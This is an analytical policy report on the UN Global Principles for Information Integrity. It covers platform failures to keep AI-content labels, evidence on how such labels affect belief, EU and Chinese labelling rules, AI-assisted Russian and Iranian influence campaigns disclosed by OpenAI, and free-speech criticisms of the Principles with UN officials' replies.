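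Even when AI-generated content is properly marked, platforms often remove the marks or fail to label it. In 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a provenance record to eight social platforms. All eight stripped the record, according to the article as reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, in a notice inside the description, where few would see it. The test used only one video, which is a small sample.

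Indicator, a publication that investigates deception online, ran a larger test the same year. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label such content. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, or about a third.

A second Indicator test in March 2026 also gave uneven results. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67 per cent. YouTube labelled roughly half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Whether content was labelled depended on the tool that made it, the device that uploaded it and the platform that received it.

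IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains some of these gaps. Instagram recognised some images from Meta's generator, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because Meta stores its AI tag in a part of the file that they apparently don't check. OpenAI and Google both use C2PA, but Pinterest picked up only OpenAI's version. The marks also vary between files. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of labelling under EU law, found only a metadata tag in an image from Meta's tool, but found C2PA metadata, a SynthID watermark and a visible watermark in a Gemini video.

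In these cases the content was marked, but platforms discarded the marks or did not read them, so the failures have little to do with forgers' skill. The Secretariat was therefore right to ask for common standards, but it did so in the section on AI actors, even though many of the marks disappear on platforms. It did not ask platforms to preserve the provenance data that arrives with an upload, which would have been one of the most useful requests it could make.

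Correcting a wrong label is difficult as well. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found that nine platforms look for embedded signals, but only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, let users appeal when human work is labeled as AI-generated. YouTube has since announced, in May 2026, automatic labels in more visible places, which creators can dispute, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*. Creators cannot dispute a label if they used YouTube's own AI tools or if C2PA metadata indicates that AI made the whole video. The second exception relies on the metadata being correct, but the Secretariat wanted users to be able to report incorrect metadata.

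### What labels do to belief

Better labelling would help only if people used the labels well, and experiments give some reason for doubt. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made people rate a headline as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants seemed to assume that "AI-generated" meant no human had checked the text.

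An AI label therefore makes readers trust an honest newsroom somewhat less if it used AI for a first draft, and a wrong label does the same to a reporter who used no AI. The Secretariat hopes that labels will "strengthen rather than undermine" trust in information as a whole. Labels would be more likely to do this if they described what the AI did, not only that it was involved.

Labels may also do too little in the most dangerous cases. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Even after a warning that this particular video was fake, many still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning. A label on the bribery recording would probably reduce the damage to the candidate but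 not undo it.

### Binding rules in the European Union and China

The Global Principles are voluntary, but two large jurisdictions have made labelling a legal duty. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that machines can detect, and those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market more time to add the machine-readable marks.

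The EU is also more exact than the Secretariat about what a mark should contain. According to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, a code of practice encourages metadata that lists the AI system, its provider, the time and, for manipulated content, the kind of change made. That would distinguish noise removal from an invented confession. The Commission's election guidelines recommend that the largest platforms clearly label synthetic media that falsely appears authentic, and keep the label when other users share it on the same platform. If someone downloads the bribery recording and posts it on another platform, that platform has to label it again.

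China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels as well as metadata, and they require platforms to check uploads. A platform that finds AI metadata in an upload must label it as synthetic. If it finds no metadata but detects other traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected synthetic. On paper, this covers the unmarked recording better than the EU's marking rules do. It is also risky in a country where the state controls the news media, because a "suspected" label would be a convenient way to discredit a genuine recording of an official.

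### The campaigns of October 2026

Real influence campaigns give a better idea of what labels can do than an imagined recording. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and that much of what the centre published was these employees' own research. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

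But such fakes were a minority of the work, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, in which they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. Their most successful hoax needed little technology. By their own account, they posed as a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events honouring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's admirers in response.

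The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and their pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles, and one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators' AI-written social media comments attracted little attention. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write convincingly enough for legitimate outlets, and that a similar Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years earlier.

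An "AI-mediated" label would have told readers of those articles very little, because many honest writers use the same tools and the lie was about who wrote them. A recording made from a ChatGPT script would not carry OpenAI's marks, because the company supplied only the words. The requests in the Global Principles that best fit these cases are for states not to run disinformation campaigns and for news outlets to keep robust editorial standards, neither of which concerns AI.

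OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The company sees only what people do with its own products, and it has an interest in making AI's role look small. But DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, reaches the compatible view that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, while their effect on public opinion remains in question.

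Guterres was less cautious when he spoke to the Security Council on 24 November 2026. He said AI had "turbocharged the spread of falsehoods" and that these falsehoods had already fuelled polarisation and weakened trust in institutions, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). OpenAI's cases support a weaker claim, that AI makes campaigns cheaper and better written. Guterres's remedies were more convincing. He asked technology companies to detect disinformation campaigns, as OpenAI had done, and called for people to meet in person to calm tensions and rebuild trust. Neither remedy depends on a label. Participants in the UN's September dialogue had also favoured direct contact with communities, Global Issues reported. Guterres also called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, which would go well beyond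 voluntary principles.

### Chatbots and private persuasion

The Global Principles deal mainly with content that one person publishes and many people see. A chatbot gives its answer to one person, who already knows that a machine wrote it, so a label adds nothing. Fact-checkers are also unlikely to see any mistakes in the answer. Citizen Portal's *Melissa Fleming and Jeremy Hymans say AI chatbots could reshape the battle* (2026), an AI-written summary of a discussion at the UN, reports that Fleming recalled ChatGPT naming a different husband for her each month. Her fellow speaker thought chatbots might also calm public debate if they relied on good sources.

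Persuasion is a harder case than error. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models. The conversations changed opinions, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A campaign or a government could use such a model to persuade millions of voters in separate conversations. The public advertising libraries that the Secretariat wants would not necessarily record these conversations, and researchers who study what spreads on platforms would have no data on them.

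The Secretariat's request for independent audits comes closest to covering AI models that influence people's political views. Researchers with safe harbour could put the same political questions to a chatbot thousands of times and publish how often it misled people or pushed them towards one side. They could not audit an open-weight model that a campaign had altered and was running privately, because they would not know it existed.

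## Are the Global Principles a form of censorship, and how did UN officials answer?

In November 2025, C-Fam, a conservative American campaign group, made the bluntest accusation of censorship. Its *UN General Assembly Expands Global Censorship* calls the Global Principles a blueprint for an "industrial censorship matrix". Other critics, including journalists and a human rights group, have raised narrower worries, some of which are harder to answer.

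### Who decides what is false?

When Guterres launched Policy Brief 8 on 12 June 2023, Alan Bulkaty of the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti asked what kind of body or framework would judge what was true and what was misinformation. It was a good question because governments share no definition of disinformation, as Guterres had admitted. C-Fam says technology companies already use the label to suppress legitimate debate about migration, climate, abortion and transgender issues, where people often disagree about values as well as facts.

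According to the United Nations transcript, Guterres replied, "I think all are needed for that." He said platforms should have systems to filter false information, civil society should be attentive and users should have more power. He added that governments could set up regulatory mechanisms, as the European Union had done, and that advertisers should avoid helping misinformation spread.

Guterres said who would take part but not who would decide when they disagreed. For example, the *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor who died after a vaccination was accurate but misleading. A vaccine charity might want platforms to demote the story, while the newspaper would object and a government might side with either. In practice the platform would decide, because it runs the filter. Still, a single body with the power to rule on truth would be worse, and Guterres did not claim that power for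 the UN.

The Secretariat dealt with the problem a little better in the Global Principles. It asks platforms to publish clear rules, enforce them consistently and let people appeal. Users can check a post against a written rule more easily than they can prove that the post is true. But the Secretariat also wants advertisers to favour outlets that "bolster information integrity", and states to provide "reliable and accurate information" in a crisis. It does not say who should judge which outlets and information meet those descriptions.

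### Demotion and demonetisation

C-Fam lists "shadow banning" and "demonetizing" among the tools that the Principles promote. Shadow banning means hiding someone's posts from other users without telling the author. The complaint is that a platform can silence people without removing their posts, because freedom to publish is of little use to them if nobody sees their work and they can't earn a living from it.

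In one of its 22 recommendations to technology companies, the United Nations asks them to act on content that "violates platform community standards and undermines human rights". It suggests measures "such as limiting algorithmic amplification, labelling and demonetization". C-Fam is therefore right that the Secretariat recommends reducing the reach and income of some content.

The criticism is wrong about the secrecy, however. The Secretariat asks companies to publish data on how they apply their moderation policies and to let researchers see which accounts they have demoted. The recommendation also covers only posts that both break the platform's rules and undermine human rights, so a claim does not qualify merely for being false or unpopular. But platforms write those rules and can change them, and the Secretariat does not explain how a single post undermines human rights.

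The United Nations brief relies on the campaigners' argument that free expression is a right but "profiting from it is not". An endnote cites the Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit group that tracks advertising placed next to disinformation. The group had found advertisements for UNICEF, the UN children's agency, beside anti-vaccine articles, and advertisements for the UN refugee agency beside anti-refugee content. UNICEF would not be censoring anyone if it refused to pay for such articles.

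The slogan is weaker as a general defence of demonetisation. Most commercial journalism needs advertising, and the Secretariat itself argues that lost advertising revenue has undermined local reporting. If losing advertisers to technology companies limits what a newspaper can publish, so does losing them because of a blocklist.

The recommendation to advertisers is more open to this objection than the one to platforms. It suggests "inclusion and exclusion lists" of outlets, but does not require that an excluded outlet has undermined anyone's rights. Such a list could deny advertising to a whole publication over a few bad articles. The Secretariat wants advertising technology companies to publish the criteria a site must meet to earn money, but it does not ask anyone to give an excluded outlet a hearing.

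The slogan also doesn't justify demotion, because most people who post online earn nothing from it. A better defence is that every ranking system puts some posts above others, and nobody has a right to have their posts recommended to strangers. Hiding posts from people who chose to follow the author is more serious, because they asked to see them. "Limiting algorithmic amplification" better describes ending recommendations to strangers, but the Secretariat doesn't rule out hiding posts from followers. It also doesn't ask platforms to tell people that they have been demoted, which they would need to know in order to appeal.

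UN officials have mostly asserted that these measures are compatible with free speech. Fleming told the Committee on Information in April 2024 that the Principles, which focus partly on "demonetizing disinformation", would reduce harm "while upholding freedom of expression", but she did not explain how. Guterres was blunter in June, when he told advertisers and the public relations industry to "stop monetizing harmful content", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Press Encounter on Global Principles for Information Integrity* (2024). "Harmful" is a much looser standard than the one for platforms.

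At the same event Guterres said that no one should be "at the mercy of an algorithm they don't control". This comes closer to answering the concern about demotion. Platforms already decide whose posts people see, for commercial reasons, so leaving their systems alone would not be neutral. But his point is a better argument for giving users control over ranking, which the Secretariat also recommends, than for asking companies to demote more posts.

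### Cover for repressive governments

At the 2023 launch, Yvonne Murray of the Irish broadcaster RTÉ noted that people often accuse journalists of disinformation, especially in authoritarian states. She asked how a code could protect journalists "without handing another stick to authoritarian Governments to beat journalists with".

Guterres replied that the code would support independent media and should not become a pretext for limiting information. He added that disinformation was "not the product of journalism", but his own brief describes media outlets that deliberately spread it for political and corporate interests. His reply also missed Murray's point, which was about officials who call honest reporting false. When she pressed him, the United Nations transcript shows, he promised to go on condemning abuses against journalists but candidly conceded much of her case by saying it was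 "not in our power to change the nature of Governments".

On the other hand, repressive governments were already passing laws against speech they called false. In March 2022, fifteen months before Guterres launched the brief, Russia made spreading "false information" about its armed forces a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. UN vocabulary might make later laws of this kind look more respectable, but it would hardly be the reason governments pass them.

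Global Partners Digital worries about weak safeguards. It wanted to keep the old principle on respect for human rights, which explicitly tied responses to falsehood and hate speech to international law. It welcomes the firmer wording against shutdowns and state disinformation and the stronger provisions for appeals, all of which it had asked for. But it fears that governments and companies will apply a voluntary text inconsistently.

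Because the Global Principles are not binding, they cannot force a platform to censor, but they also cannot force a minister who quotes them to observe their protections for speech.

Those protections are considerable on paper. The United Nations repeats the three-part test, opposes all internet shutdowns, and tells states that limits on expression must be exceptional and must not "stifle freedom of expression" in practice. It also wants civil society to participate fully when governments regulate.

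Disclosure is the most practical safeguard. The Secretariat asks platforms to publish states' requests for "content removal or placement", and asks states to be open about their demands on technology companies and media organisations. This would expose quiet official pressure on platforms, which C-Fam accuses the US State Department and the European Union of organising. Disclosure would probably work least well in repressive countries, where a government can forbid companies to reveal its requests.

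The three-part test can be used to check how far a government could rely on the Principles to justify censorship. A law ordering platforms to demote "risks to the integrity of the information ecosystem", the Secretariat's phrase, would fail on legality because nobody could tell from those words which posts were lawful. It would also fail on legitimacy unless the government could show a threat to public health, national security or another listed interest, since information integrity is not on the list. It would do better on necessity because demotion restricts speech less than removal does, but the government would still have to show that demotion was likely to protect the interest at stake.

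A government that copied the Secretariat's language into a law restricting speech would therefore probably break the rule the Secretariat tells it to follow. The Secretariat could have made the document harder to abuse by adding one sentence stating that its terms are not legal definitions.

#### The duty to prohibit incitement

One recommendation does ask states to ban speech, by reminding them of their treaty duty to prohibit war propaganda and hateful incitement. This is the best textual evidence for C-Fam's charge, but the duty already existed under article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 20 requires states to ban hate speech only when it amounts to incitement, not when it is merely offensive or false. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, has said that these bans must also pass the three-part test.

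Guterres's Policy Brief 8 recommended the Rabat Plan of Action, UN guidance from 2012 on how states should apply the ban on incitement. The Global Principles list the plan among the resources at the back but don't mention it in the recommendation, where lawmakers would be more likely to see it.

When the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, it entered a reservation that article 20 does not authorise or require any American action that would restrict speech or association protected by the US Constitution and laws. The Secretariat writes as if the duty applied equally to every country. An American diplomat would have good legal grounds for objecting to that sentence, but the reservation does not relieve any other country of the duty.

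### The UN as an interested party

C-Fam wrongly claims that a General Assembly resolution in 2025 "ceded authority" to the Secretary-General and other UN bodies to set censorship policy for the whole world and all private companies. The Assembly has no such authority over companies to cede, and the Principles are voluntary.

A more modest complaint, which is harder to dismiss, is that the UN wants to reduce falsehoods online when many claims circulating there are about the UN itself. The Secretariat's central unit is meant to address risks "affecting United Nations mandate delivery and substantive priorities". Those priorities include climate policy and development, on which people can reasonably disagree with the UN.

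Critics could cite parts of Fleming's April 2024 speech. She described crisis communication cells, then working on Ukraine, Sudan, Haiti, and Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territory, which "tackle disinformation and reputational issues". An accurate report of misconduct is also a reputational issue, so giving the same team both jobs is risky. She also said her department was trying to "lead the narrative", and complained that platform algorithms often limit the reach of reliable information, including the UN's own. The UN could therefore gain readers if platforms changed their ranking systems.

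Fleming said that on climate her department counters "delayism, deflection, division, and doomism", which she called the strategies of disinformation actors. Oil companies may well use them, and some of the claims involved are false. But a voter who thinks her country should cut emissions more slowly is expressing an opinion.

Officials defend this work mainly on safety grounds. In 2023 Guterres said that attacks on peacekeeping and aid operations had made their work more dangerous, and in 2024 he said staff faced "a tsunami of falsehoods and absurd conspiracy theories". The peacekeepers' surveys support his claim about the danger. But accusations against the UN are sometimes true. Haitians blamed a peacekeepers' camp for the cholera outbreak that began in 2010, and the UN did not acknowledge its part until 2016. A monitoring team in 2011 could easily have classed this accusation as a dangerous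 rumour.

Whether the unit's work amounts to censorship depends largely on what it does with its findings. Answering critics with its own communications, as Guterres planned, is not censorship, but asking platforms to take down or demote critics' posts would be much closer to it. The Secretariat wants platforms to publish requests from states, but the UN is not a state, so platforms could follow the recommendation fully without revealing any request from UN officials. Adding the UN to that recommendation would have been easy, and a better answer to critics than another assurance about free expression.

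### What governments have said

Some governments worried about sovereignty before the Principles existed. According to United Nations meeting coverage, Thailand told the General Assembly's Fourth Committee in October 2023 that the proposed code would set a "gold standard", but insisted that member states must keep the main responsibility for applying, monitoring and enforcing rules on platforms. This objection differs from C-Fam's, since a government might want that control to restrict speech more freely.

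The American position hardened in 2025. In 2024, the Fourth Committee had approved two resolutions on information without a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *Concluding Its Information Debate, Fourth Committee Emphasizes Need to Fight Misinformation*. The Committee on Information also adopted its two texts by consensus in 2025. Afterwards, Ian Philips, a director in Fleming's department, said that the Principles had a key role in developing healthy information environments, the United Nations reported.

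Member states disagreed openly that November in the Third Committee, which deals with human rights and social issues. C-Fam reports that the United States, Argentina and Paraguay voted against a resolution that it says endorses the Global Principles, while 169 states voted in favour and four abstained. It quotes an American diplomat who objected to "frameworks that undermine state sovereignty and undermine free speech" and to a centralised model of AI regulation. C-Fam also says the Biden administration had supported the first version of the resolution two years earlier.

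Information integrity was probably only part of the reason for the American vote. A US statement reproduced in Human Rights Voices' *U.S. Explanations of Positions on UNGA 80 Third Committee Resolutions* (2025) describes a general policy of "getting the UN back to basics" and moving away from "bloated, ideological multilateralism". According to the United Nations, Denmark complained in December on behalf of the European Union that almost all resolutions previously passed by consensus had gone to a vote that year.

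The Committee on Information, to which the United States has long belonged, continued to decide by consensus in 2026, according to the United Nations. But a government can let a text pass while disagreeing with parts of it.

The Human Rights Council also adopted its July 2026 resolution on disinformation by consensus. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression* reports that the resolution urges governments not to run or sponsor disinformation campaigns "for political or other purposes". The consensus is not evidence of American views, because Donald Trump had ended US participation in the council in February 2025.

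Russia accuses Western governments of censorship. On 28 September 2026 RIA Novosti reported that the Russian Foreign Ministry had demanded that the UN human rights office, UNESCO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe act to end the West's "repressive censorship". On 3 November Sputnik Arabic, another Russian state outlet, quoted Yevgeny Uspensky, the spokesman for Russia's UN mission, as saying that attempts to push alternative views out of the information space were continuing in Western countries. The same day Thicknesse told the Fourth Committee that the Kremlin spends about £1.3 billion a year manipulating information, and that Britain had announced 31 more sanctions aimed at Russian disinformation networks.

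Russia's 2022 law makes it a poor advocate for free expression, but its complaint points to a weakness in the Principles. After the invasion of Ukraine, the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from broadcasting in its member states. The ban may be justified on grounds of national security or public order, but it limits expression and so has to pass the three-part test. If the Secretariat had kept the brief's warning about bans on media outlets, it could have held Russia and the EU to the same explicit standard.
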